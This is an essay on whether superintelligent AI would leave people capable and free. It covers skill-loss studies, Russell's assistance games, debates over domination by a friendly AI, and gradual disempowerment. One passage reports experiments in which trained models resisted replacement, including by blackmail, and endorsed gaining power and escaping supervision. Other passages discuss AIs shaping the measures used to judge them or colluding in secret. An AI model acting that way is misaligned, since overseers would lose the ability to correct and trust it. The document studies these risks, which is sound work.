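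The people with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, or roughly two grades, and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while a typical participant with AI ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by having to work out what was wrong.

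They also watched recordings of the people who had the assistant and sorted them by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
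| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers to begin with. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and covered a single tool. Still, participants who copied out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it in, which suggests that the higher scores came from thinking.

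The study's pilots may be more relevant to Russell's argument than its main result. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. These participants were paid for the task but had no use for what it taught, which is roughly the position of a pupil in the future Russell describes.

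AI can also teach very well. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in a well-run class and another at home with an AI tutor. The researchers designed the tutor to go one step at a time and let students do the reasoning. On tests straight afterwards, the students' gains were about twice as large with the tutor, and they typically spent less time. The experiment covered only two lessons and did not test what students remembered months later.

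Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Of these, 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had previously been beyond them, and some reported learning new skills. But a developer who can now build a website with AI may find it hard to tell how much of the skill is hers.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete with no check on their use of AI, from 2018 to 2025. It matched them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that people who used AI to support their practice tended to qualify, while those who used it to avoid practising did not. This was not an experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But it shows how an exam without AI can give people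 a reason to learn when the work they submit would look the same whether or not they had learned.

Current AI can help people learn or let them avoid learning, depending largely on whether they still do the thinking. If the Harvard result holds up, a child in 2040 could have a better teacher than any prince in history, but Russell asks why she would bother with the lessons. These studies can't answer that, because most of the people in them had an exam, a contest or a career to work towards.

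If learning did decline, people might not notice for a long time. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current data on AI adoption mostly track how people use skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether the next generation is acquiring skills. A law firm could handle more cases every year while its trainees learned very little, because its partners had trained before AI came into use. The problem would not show in the firm's accounts until those partners retired. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale, and the evidence so far would not support that claim.

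### When losing a skill matters

People have lost many skills to technology without becoming feeble. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. The king was probably right, as few people can now recite an epic from memory. But readers gained access to far more than anyone could memorise, and the long work of learning to read well trained their judgement.

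Calculators did less harm than many parents feared. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was American fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use. A tool may do more damage if children start using it while they are still learning the skill it replaces.

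*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on that judgement. By this standard, a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars loses no power over her life if she has satellite navigation.

The ability to notice when something has gone wrong and the ability to learn seem especially important to keep. A shopkeeper who can't do long division can still see that £4,000 is the wrong price for a loaf, and someone who can learn can replace almost any skill she loses. Writing and calculators mostly left both abilities intact. They also left people plenty of other thinking to do. People who use a calculator to add up a column of figures still have to decide which figures belong in it, but a superintelligence could make that decision too.

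Machines may one day make no mistakes with bridges and blood tests, and people would then waste their time looking for them. This argument is weaker for questions that depend on what a person cares about. A machine might predict the consequences of a divorce better than either spouse could, but the couple would still have to decide which consequences they could live with. If they had got out of the habit of making such decisions, even a perfect adviser would have little basis for advising them.

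Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people are already handing over this kind of judgement. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, an AI system read and rated the conversations. It looked for cases where Claude might lead users to believe something false, and cases where users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

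Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. With moderate cases included, the rate reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and stayed under 1% in those about software. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next one. A few regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found direct evidence in only 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values in this way, but they consider that an undercount because most people who regret a message will not go back and tell the chatbot.

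This is weak evidence that AI is making people less capable. The researchers looked at each conversation on its own, so they could not tell whether anyone's judgement had got worse, and a man who asks for help with one awkward text may be able to write it himself. Worrying cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among the conversations that users chose to rate. The researchers do not know why, and a different sort of user may have started leaving ratings.

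In *Closing Thoughts*, a collection of short essays by Zimmer, Wallach and colleagues, the data-ethics scholar Michael Zimmer argues that relying on AI for thinking could weaken people's ability to frame problems, weigh evidence and live with uncertainty. He says he sees this clearly in the classroom. Another contributor, Adam Thierer, has more faith in people's ability to cope. These are both opinions, and Zimmer expects AI to remain a set of limited tools for the next decade or two.

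### How a machine could learn when to refuse

Russell's technical reply to his worry that people will become less capable is a machine that sometimes refuses to help, like a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces. For this to work, the machine has to infer that a person wants to stay capable even when she asks it to do the job for her.

Researchers model the problem as an assistance game between a person and a machine that is unsure what she wants. The machine starts with a range of guesses, each with a probability. As it watches the person, it gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what she does:

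probability of a wish, given her behaviour ∝ probability of that behaviour, given the wish × earlier probability of the wish.

A woman engaged to a Spaniard might ask her AI assistant to write to his parents in Spanish. She may want only a good letter, or she may want to learn to write one herself. Suppose the assistant starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%, then takes into account that she joined a Spanish evening class last month. If 60% of people who wanted to learn would do that, but only 10% of people who didn't, the probability that she wants to learn rises to 86%. Her request for the letter lowers it only to 80%, because on a busy evening perhaps 60% of would-be learners would ask for one, compared with 90% of everyone else. The assistant might then offer to correct her draft instead, or ask which she would prefer.

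The numbers are invented, but they show why the machine needs to account for human weakness. If it assumed that people always do what they most want, it would conclude from her request that she did not care about learning Spanish. In Russell's chess example, a machine that watched someone blunder and assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose.

He also cites a result that machines which know nothing of a person's preferences will still tend to take "empowering" actions, which widen the range of things the person can do. This tendency guards against a loss of options rather than against enfeeblement. A machine that will write any letter in any language gives the woman more options than her evening class does, and she could have all of them without knowing a word of Spanish.

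### Whether refusal would keep people capable

People's immediate wants often conflict with what they want on reflection, and AI companies have much more evidence about the immediate wants. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they risked being misled or handing over their judgement. Developers use such ratings to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the assistant to give answers that score well. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it still sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

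Developers could collect better evidence, for example by asking people six months later whether they were glad of the help. But some people might well be glad, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Russell's reply therefore protects competence only for people who value it. If a man thinks it over for a month and decides that he never wants to learn to cook, a machine that respects his preferences should cook for him.

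That is more troubling because preferences change, and the machine may help to change them. Russell asks whether it should serve who someone is in 2022 or who she will be in 2035. He also warns that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

People could become enfeebled without any manipulation. Russell thinks that children probably pick up preferences partly by working out what would explain the behaviour of the people around them. Suppose the first generation to live with superintelligence wants to stay capable, so its machines refuse to do some tasks for people, but most adults still sometimes let machines do what they could do themselves. Their children see people relying on machines for a good deal, and grow up wanting machines to do a little more. Machines that learned those children's preferences accurately would refuse less often, so the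 grandchildren would see even less effort. The wish to be capable could die out this way even if every generation got what it wanted.

This seems to be the most serious problem with Russell's reply, because it arises even if the technology works perfectly. Designers could have the machines keep serving the first generation's wishes, but then people in 2150 would be living by the preferences of people they had never met. Schools and families could try to pass on the wish to stay capable, as they do now. In that case, culture would be protecting people from enfeeblement, and the machines would only be serving the preferences it had shaped.

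Competition makes it harder for assistants to withhold help for the user's own good. A parent's refusal works because a five-year-old can't switch parents, but an adult whose assistant tells her to write her own letter can switch to one that will write it for her. Russell calls the slope towards over-helpful machines "very slippery indeed". Companies already offer study modes that explain things instead of just doing them, and Shen and Tamkin mention versions for both ChatGPT and Claude, but users have to choose them. A government could require every assistant to hold back on certain tasks, much as the programming contests ban AI. That would be harder to enforce than the contests' rule, which applies for only a few hours in a supervised hall.

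Such a law would also be paternalistic, as would a machine that refused on its own initiative. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively help people to flourish, but distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". If the woman tells her assistant in January to stop writing her Spanish letters, and it refuses when she begs for one in March, it is carrying out her own decision. It would be imposing a goal on her if it refused because the company had decided that all its customers ought to learn languages. Laukkonen and colleagues would let people choose their system, including one that simply follows instructions.

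Letting adults decide whether their AI assistant holds back help so that they learn seems right, and it answers much of the complaint about paternalism. It does less to prevent enfeeblement, because the people who would benefit most from such an assistant may be the least likely to ask for one. Children can't give meaningful consent, so their parents would have to choose for them. That may work well while parents remember being glad they learned something difficult, but less well if later generations of parents never had that experience.

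The comparison with a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces fails in two ways. Parents stop mainly because the child will one day have to manage without their help, but people might never have to manage without a superintelligence. It could then justify refusing to help only by the value of being capable for its own sake, which is harder to explain to someone in a hurry. A parent's authority also ends when the child grows up. A machine that decided throughout people's lives which tasks they must do for themselves might keep them very capable, but they would never outgrow its authority.

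## Freedom under a benevolent and far more powerful AI

An AI with lasting authority over people might use it gently or never use it. Whether those people would still be free depends on what freedom is, which philosophers have long disputed.

### The slave with a kind master

On the more familiar view, a person is free to the extent that nobody interferes with her. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in 1958. By this standard, a woman is free to leave her country if no guard stops her at the border, whatever the government thinks about her leaving.

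The philosopher Philip Pettit objects that this view wrongly counts a slave with a kind master as free. Suppose the master lets him marry, travel and choose his work, and never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he can act only with the master's permission, and the master could sell him tomorrow. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) discusses Pettit's similar example of a horse that still wears a bridle, though its rider lets it wander where it likes.

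Pettit concludes that freedom is non-domination, a view he traces to the republican tradition in political thought. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the person subject to it has no control over it. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, distinguishes freedom in this sense from an absence of interference. A slave is unfree even when his master leaves him alone, while a tax interferes with people without dominating them if they control the government that sets it.

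### Why a friendly AI would still be a master

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has said he likes the idea. In 2023 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow used Pettit's theory to argue that nobody should. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
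2. An agent with that power dominates the people who live under it, whether or not it ever interferes.
3. People who live under domination are unfree.
4. So people living with a superintelligence would be unfree, however friendly it was.

Sparrow concludes that solving the alignment problem would not make superintelligence attractive, and that we should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Luck illustrates why this matters with air travel. Most people board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that ended with everyone released after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds.

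The first premise is partly a claim about future technology, and Adam Bales warns in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that philosophers are often poorly placed to answer such empirical questions. A system can be intelligent without being powerful. For example, a brilliant system that only proposed drug molecules to chemists could hardly interfere in anyone's private life. But the superintelligence in Russell's question ends drudgery, so it would presumably run farms, hospitals and power stations. It is hard to see how it could do that without being able to interfere in almost anything.

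One objection to the second premise is that a friendly AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow replies that citizens are free under a government only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them, by overthrowing it if necessary. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even if it always listened to people, it would do so only because it chose to.

Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test: free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are much richer than others. He expects that people would instead try to please the AI, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners. This seems doubtful, since flattery works on human masters because they are vain, and an AI that rewarded it would not be very friendly.

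The third premise is the most controversial among philosophers. Defenders of negative liberty, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think they can explain why the slave is unfree without Pettit's theory. On their view, he is unfree because his master might well interfere if he were rude or ran away, so there are many things he cannot do unpunished. If it were certain that the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, the slave would have lost very little freedom. Pettit replies that if freedom depended on how likely the master was to interfere, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master, which sounds more like adapting to slavery than escaping it.

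That reply works well for human masters but is weaker for an AI that nobody needs to flatter. People who care only about what will happen to them have little reason to fear such an AI. But those who share Pettit's intuition about the slave will find it hard to give up when the master is a machine. It also matters for a civilisation's agency that people would have only as much say as the AI allowed, and would lose it if the AI changed its mind.

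### Luck's comparison with God

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us. Sparrow concludes that nobody should want one, but his argument also needs the premise that we should want to be free, which Luck denies. He thinks we should want a good deal of freedom, but not as much as possible.

Luck argues for this by putting God in the AI's place. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore good. Such a God might never intervene in the world, but he could, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate us applies to God at least as well, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's whole argument ought to hope that God does not exist. Luck expects that many people, including some atheists, will find this hard to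 accept.

Some people will readily accept that the objection to living under such an AI applies to God too. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. But even believers could welcome God and reject the AI. On Swinburne's account God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make the AI good and could fail. People would also be choosing to create the AI, and they can accept an authority they were born under while refusing to create a new one.

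Luck's other argument compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI gives people technologies that let them live in extreme luxury. They grow corrupt and decide to attack alien civilisations that might one day threaten them. In the first future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be under a power that interferes only when it is right to do so.

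The example shows that domination can be better than a massacre, but it involves people attacking somebody else. Most societies already let the police stop a man who is attacking his neighbour. Power over whether he smokes or whom he marries would need a different justification. Luck recognises that the AI should not always step in. He thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child a little too harshly, and right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette. But the AI would decide where to draw the line between those cases, and people who disagreed could not appeal.

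Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they seem to. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, and Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone. Both consider the loss of freedom a real drawback. Sparrow thinks only spectacular benefits could justify it, whereas Luck thinks the loss would be acceptable if the AI interfered only when it was right to do so.

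### Pets, children, patients and citizens

Many people and animals already live under somebody else's power, and we do not object to every case.

A dog's owner decides what it eats, whether it has puppies and often when it dies. This seems acceptable partly because a dog has no plans for its life that the owner could overrule. A person has such plans, so the same treatment would take more from her. But the comparison with pets also exaggerates the problem, because owners interfere with their dogs constantly. An AI that left people alone would be more like the kind master, who could interfere but doesn't, than like a dog's owner.

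Children with good parents are a harder case for Sparrow. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, whose work Luck draws on, argues that parents do dominate their children and that we should allow it. Removing the parents' power would require supervising families so closely that children would lose the intimacy and care they need. She thinks we should aim for the least dominating way of raising children that still gives them intimacy and care.

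Parents' power is easier to accept because children outgrow it, and because a teacher or a court can step in if parents abuse it. A superintelligence would have nobody above it to step in. Luck notes that someone could argue, though he does not, that adults are like children next to a superintelligence, too immature to govern themselves. But adults' right to run their own lives does not depend on being the most intelligent. If it did, more intelligent people would be entitled to make other adults' personal decisions for them.

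A surgeon has more power over the body of an anaesthetised patient than most masters ever used over a slave's. But the patient is not in the slave's position, because she chose the operation, the surgeon may do only what she agreed to, and she can complain or sue when she wakes up. She has control before and after the operation, though not during it. People might give an AI authority over something like flood defences on similar terms, for five years at a time, if they could really take it back. If they could not, their original consent would matter much less, since a man who willingly signs himself into slavery is still a slave. Pettit, too, does not think that consent alone removes domination.

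The judges of a constitutional court can strike down a law that most people voted for, and voters usually can't dismiss them. But lawyers can read the judgment and explain what is wrong with it, and a large enough majority can amend the constitution. The court also relies on other people to enforce its decisions.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that these checks work because those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A diligent reader can follow even a judge's 200-page opinion, but a superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow, even with full access to its workings. Rost distinguishes this from ordinary opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI systems might fix. The AI could offer a simple explanation, but people would struggle to check that it had given its real reasons.

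People could instead judge the AI by its results, as they judge a central bank partly by inflation. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate authority, but expects it to get harder as the gap in ability widens, because the AI could foresee and shape the measures people used to assess it. Legislators can also question even a secretive central bank and replace its governors, but with a superintelligence these checks might fail together, because both would depend on people's ability to tell how well it was doing. Rost assumes a single AI, but accepts that several AIs with different aims might check one another. People would then need a way to know that the AIs were not secretly cooperating.

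This may overstate how much understanding freedom requires. A patient can refuse chemotherapy without knowing any biochemistry. If people could always enforce a refusal against a superintelligence, they might not need to understand its reasoning to be free, although they would sometimes refuse things that would have helped them.

Suppose everyone in a country depends on an AI that runs the hospitals and the food supply. It would shut down as soon as they voted for that, but thousands would die in the first week. Rost says that a formal right to override an AI is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. That seems right about their agency, since a choice between obedience and disaster does not give them an effective say. It is less clear that the AI dominates them. People also depend on the electricity grid for their lives, but the grid has no will, so it does not dominate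 them. A company that owned the grid and could cut off anyone it liked would dominate them. Similarly, an employee who is free to resign but would go hungry if she did is at her employer's mercy.

People already leave some harmful systems switched on. The host of 80,000 Hours observed in the introduction to his interview with Russell that a company may keep running a recommendation algorithm because it makes money, even if it is bad for society.

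The freedom to switch an AI off is worth more if switching it off does less harm. A country whose doctors can still operate and whose farmers can still farm without AI could survive long enough to repair or replace it. This gives people a reason to keep skills they don't need from day to day, even if machines are better at everything, because those skills might allow them to switch the AI off.

### An AI that cannot want to interfere

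Engineers might avoid the problem by building an AI that could not want to act against people's wishes. Sparrow thinks such an AI would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. That does not seem to follow, since most of us eat food prepared by friends who could poison it if they wanted to, and we do not think they dominate us.

Pettit defines power as arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests and opinions of those it affects. An AI whose design forced it to track them would therefore not have arbitrary power in that respect. Sparrow himself accepts that people could stay free alongside an AI that was unable to act against their interests, but he doubts that something with such limited desires would be an agent. Luck replies convincingly that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

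Sparrow's other doubts are more serious. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and he points out that an AI with fixed motives might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of what is good for us. Russell's design is meant to avoid the second danger by having the machine keep learning what people want. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the machine would keep itself in working order only because that was useful to people, so it would not need a separate instruction to protect itself.

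If such a machine worked perfectly, it would be odd to call it anyone's master, but people would still have to know that it worked. A wife who has learned over thirty years that her husband would never hurt her has good grounds for trusting him. She has seen him through illness and debt, and being human herself, she understands people fairly well. Perhaps only another superintelligence could confirm that a superintelligence was incapable of wanting to interfere. People might then be free without being able to know it, and the eyeball test would wrongly class them as unfree.

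It also matters whether people could change the AI's design. If the kind master took a drug that left him permanently unable to give orders, his slave would be much safer but still not free, because the slave could not go to court or own his house. Similarly, if engineers fixed an AI's motives in 2035 and nobody could alter them afterwards, people in 2100 would have a reliable protector that they had not chosen and could not replace. They would be better off than pets, but they would have less agency than people who could revise the arrangement.

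### The people who give the orders

If an AI wants only what its controllers want, the controllers hold the power to interfere with other people. A chief executive who could tell a superintelligence to ruin anyone she liked, and whom it always obeyed, would dominate everyone else, with the AI as her instrument. The same would be true of a president or a small committee. In this case Sparrow's argument does not depend on what a machine can want, because human beings plainly can want to interfere with one another.

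An AI that refused cruel orders would offer some protection. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested whether training can produce such an AI without making it resist human control. They trained language models on three different sets of written principles. The Virtuous models were trained to pursue excellence, honesty and justice, with a sense of their own dignity and autonomy. The Subordinate models were trained to obey and to accept the role humans gave them, using principles drawn from Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". The Generic models were trained to be helpful and harmless.

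The researchers then asked the models whether they would make each of 779 statements, such as that they would benefit from having more power or less supervision. They also put larger models in simulated workplaces. In some tests, another AI played a colleague who pressed the model to give up access or authority. In others, the model read emails about a plan to replace it or limit what it could do, and could respond by arguing or by blackmailing someone.

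The Virtuous models were the most likely to endorse the statements about power and independence, and they resisted more than the Subordinate models did in the simulated workplaces. But the Subordinate models were more willing to help users with harassment, misinformation and illegal acts. Del Pinal and colleagues point out that an AI that defers to human authorities even against its own judgement is easier for people to misuse.

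This dilemma is less severe than it sounds, at least for present systems. The principles for the Virtuous models included valuing autonomy, so it is not very surprising that these models endorsed statements about wanting more of it. Some of the traits that counted as risky, such as a wish to be more creative, are alarming only in an extremely powerful system. On the main test of misuse, the Generic models based on the smallest language model did about as well as the Virtuous ones while endorsing fewer of the risky statements. A compromise may therefore be possible, but none of these models was anywhere near superintelligent, and nobody knows whether a compromise would hold in one that was.

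If it did not hold, people would have to choose between an obedient AI with human masters and an AI that used its own judgement. Many might prefer the second, especially if they disliked the likely masters. Luck's argument would support them, provided the AI's judgement was good. But it would be strange to call that a victory for human freedom. A third option is to share control of an obedient AI so widely that nobody could use it against the rest. That would depend on political institutions continuing to work.

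### If the servant can be wronged

An AI powerful enough to rule people may also have interests of its own, in which case keeping it obedient forever could be wrong. Russell told 80,000 Hours that people have to keep control of AI, but that if the machines have subjective experience and control means making them suffer without limit, "we really can't proceed with this enterprise at all".

Russell's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that designers could make the machines extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell objected that we would not want to give humans drugs that made them happy to be servants forever, and he called this "the North Korea model almost".

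Bales (2024) argues for this reaction in *Against Willing Servitude*. He imagines AIs that matter morally for their own sake and are about as sophisticated as humans. They enjoy serving people, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time but do not want to. He thinks creating them would still impair their autonomy. Such an AI wants to vacuum because somebody else wants a clean room, and all its other wishes also trace back to somebody else's. It resembles a wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She may be happy, but she does not seem to respect herself. The AI's makers would also disrespect it by shaping its will to suit their own purposes.

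Bales claims that there is a strong moral reason not to create willing servants, though other reasons might outweigh it. In his view, an AI's happy life doesn't make it acceptable to create the AI as a servant, even if it would not otherwise have existed. He compares this to a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which would be wrong even if the child's life was worth living. The comparison is imperfect, because a slave child would have a far worse life than an AI that enjoyed its work and could leave. But it shows that a being can have a life worth living and still have been wronged by whoever created it. People also bred labradors to enjoy fetching, and few of us think that was wrong, but Bales answers that labradors want plenty of things that have nothing to do with us.

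He does not object to every AI that helps people. An AI could serve humans to some extent and keep its autonomy if it had a range of other desires, many of which it could develop or give up for itself. That seems a decent arrangement for an AI about as capable as a person, but it would be much riskier with a superintelligence, which might come to resent interruptions to its own projects. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent can flourish only if it is free to pursue its own projects, and that such an agent would typically resist arbitrary attempts to stop it. They do not predict that it would turn against people, and it might well decide to let them flourish, but their flourishing "would not be entirely up to us".

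*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this as less of a problem. It argues that a being's right to freedom should depend on what kind of mind it has, not on whether it is biological, and that individual humans could still thrive in a world increasingly dominated by AIs, for example by benefiting from the wealth the AIs created. The principle about minds is attractive, but people can be rich and still be dominated, so the post's conclusion about human thriving would bother anyone who agrees with Sparrow.

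If superintelligent AI had moral status, the arrangement that keeps humans safest might be wrong to impose, and humans might not be free under the arrangement that is fairest to the AI. People could avoid this conflict by building only machines that have no interests of their own. To do so, they would need a reliable way to tell which machines have interests, and philosophers and scientists still disagree about what consciousness is and whether a machine could have it.

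## Whether human societies would still steer themselves

People could lose their say over where their society goes even if AI had no interests of its own and so no wish to rule anybody. Companies, ministries and households might each give AI one job after another because it did the job better. After enough of these sensible decisions, very little might depend on people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* and contrasted it with the sudden takeover that most writing on AI risk describes. They argue that it could end in a permanent loss of human influence even if no machine ever sought power. The process resembles Russell's slow route, in which people hand over tasks and forget how to do them, but it could also happen to people who kept all their skills if nobody had any use for them.

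### Why institutions serve people

On this account, people influence institutions explicitly, when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions cannot run without them. A bus company that treats its drivers badly enough will lose them, and its managers know this even if no driver ever complains.

Being needed as workers and soldiers has sometimes helped people win the vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. Many of the new voters had fought in the First World War or made shells for it, which made it hard for politicians to refuse them.

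The argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people control them explicitly, and partly because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight.
2. AI will come to do most of this more cheaply or better.
3. Competition will push out organisations that keep people in these roles anyway.
4. So economies, cultures and states will depend on people less, which removes one reason for serving them.
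5. Explicit control will weaken too, because that dependence has helped to support it.
6. So people will lose influence over all three, perhaps for good.

Russell more or less grants the second premise in his question, since a superintelligence that ended drudgery would do most of the work. The third and fifth premises are more doubtful.

### The pressure in each system

Most adults influence the economy by earning and spending money. A town full of nurses and plumbers has cafés because they can pay for coffee. If machines did their jobs and nobody replaced their wages, businesses would have more reason to serve whoever owned the machines. In the extreme case, a mining company and a robot manufacturer could both grow by selling copper and robots to each other, without selling anything to households.

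Companies may stop having people check AI's work even if their managers would rather not. Suppose one insurer has its staff check every claim, which takes two days, while a rival lets AI settle claims in a second at a tenth of the cost. The first insurer will lose customers, including some who would prefer a human check but not at that price. Its managers will be under pressure to stop checking, and its shareholders may eventually question whether the managers are worth their salaries. Any company has a reason to review less when human review becomes the bottleneck, as The Decoder reports it already has for computer code at Anthropic.

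O'Neill and colleagues blame an economy devoted to endless growth. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". A society content with having enough would feel less pressure to replace people. But competition with other countries could still create that pressure. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, and it still took part in an arms race.

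In culture, the pressure comes from competition for attention. Until recently an idea could spread only if people found it worth repeating, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI can now write an article, recommend it and summarise it for a reader who never opens it. A newspaper that writes one version of each story may lose readers to a site that generates a thousand, each tailored to hold a particular reader's attention. Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture would then evolve in ways that don't benefit people. This would also affect politics, because people decide how to vote partly by reading and arguing. Voters who got all their opinions from such a site could get the result they voted for in every election without really steering their society.

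Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not attack the Russian parliament building. Machines that obeyed whoever held the passwords would carry out such an order. Yet a government that kept human officers in charge of every decision might lose a war to one that did not, so even a leader who valued the officers' consciences would be under pressure to replace the officers with machines.

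The law could change in a similar way. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts for their own tasks and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. People might then live under rules that AI drafted mostly for disputes between AIs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which humans "retain voting rights and formal authority" but power has moved elsewhere. In this account, officials delegate more because human deliberation comes to look inefficient, and people get out of practice until they can no longer contest the results.

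People have often used one of these systems to repair another. When factories in nineteenth-century Britain worked children for twelve hours a day, campaigners used newspapers and petitions to push Parliament into limiting the hours. Such repairs would be harder if all three weakened together. People without wages have less to give to a party, a union or a newspaper, while AI companies have more to spend on lobbying. A government that depends on those companies for revenue may then regulate them lightly, which would let the companies replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think losses in one system would speed up losses in the others.

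### An invented country

A made-up example shows how people's bargaining power might weaken. A democratic government raises 100 billion crowns a year, 60% of it from taxes on labour. (In rich countries, income taxes and social security contributions, most of them on wages, supply roughly half of tax revenue.) Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs and the economy booms. The government now raises 300 billion crowns a year, of which 250 billion comes from AI companies and only 15 billion, or 5%, from taxes on labour.

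Suppose that half the workforce goes on strike for a month, or that people refuse to pay a third of the tax due on wages for a year. Counting only the lost taxes on labour, the government's losses would be:

| | When labour supplies 60% of revenue | When labour supplies 5% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One-month strike by half the workforce | 30% of that month's revenue | 2.5% of that month's revenue |
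| Year-long refusal to pay a third of taxes on labour | 20% of that year's revenue | 1.7% of that year's revenue |

The table understates how much strikes would change. In the first period, a strike would also stop trains and close hospitals, and ministers would probably be negotiating within days. In the second, machines would keep the trains running, and many people couldn't strike because they would have no job.

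Elections are different, because everyone would still have one vote and the votes could still decide who governs. Voting might even matter more, as the main influence people had left. But suppose a president loses an election and refuses to go. In the first period, people could make the country ungovernable by striking and refusing to pay taxes. In the second, this would do him little harm, and he would fall only if judges, officials and whoever controlled the government's AI systems took the voters' side. Elections would work as well as before while everyone followed the rules, but people would have much less power to enforce the result if someone broke them.

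A party that won by promising to tax AI companies more heavily could also struggle to keep that promise, since those companies would supply five-sixths of the budget and could threaten to leave. But data centres are hard to move, and a government that controls the police and the electricity grid could threaten the companies in return. It would also have three times its former revenue, so it could treat its citizens much better than before if it chose to.

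### What happened in states that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Governments that get most of their money from oil, rather than from taxing people's work, lack the financial reason, and many have neglected schools and other public services. This is part of what economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" when governments and companies earn their money from AI. Most parents might still want a human teacher for their children, for example, but governments would have little financial reason to fund schools. That would add to Russell's worry about education, because children who did want to learn might have nowhere to go.

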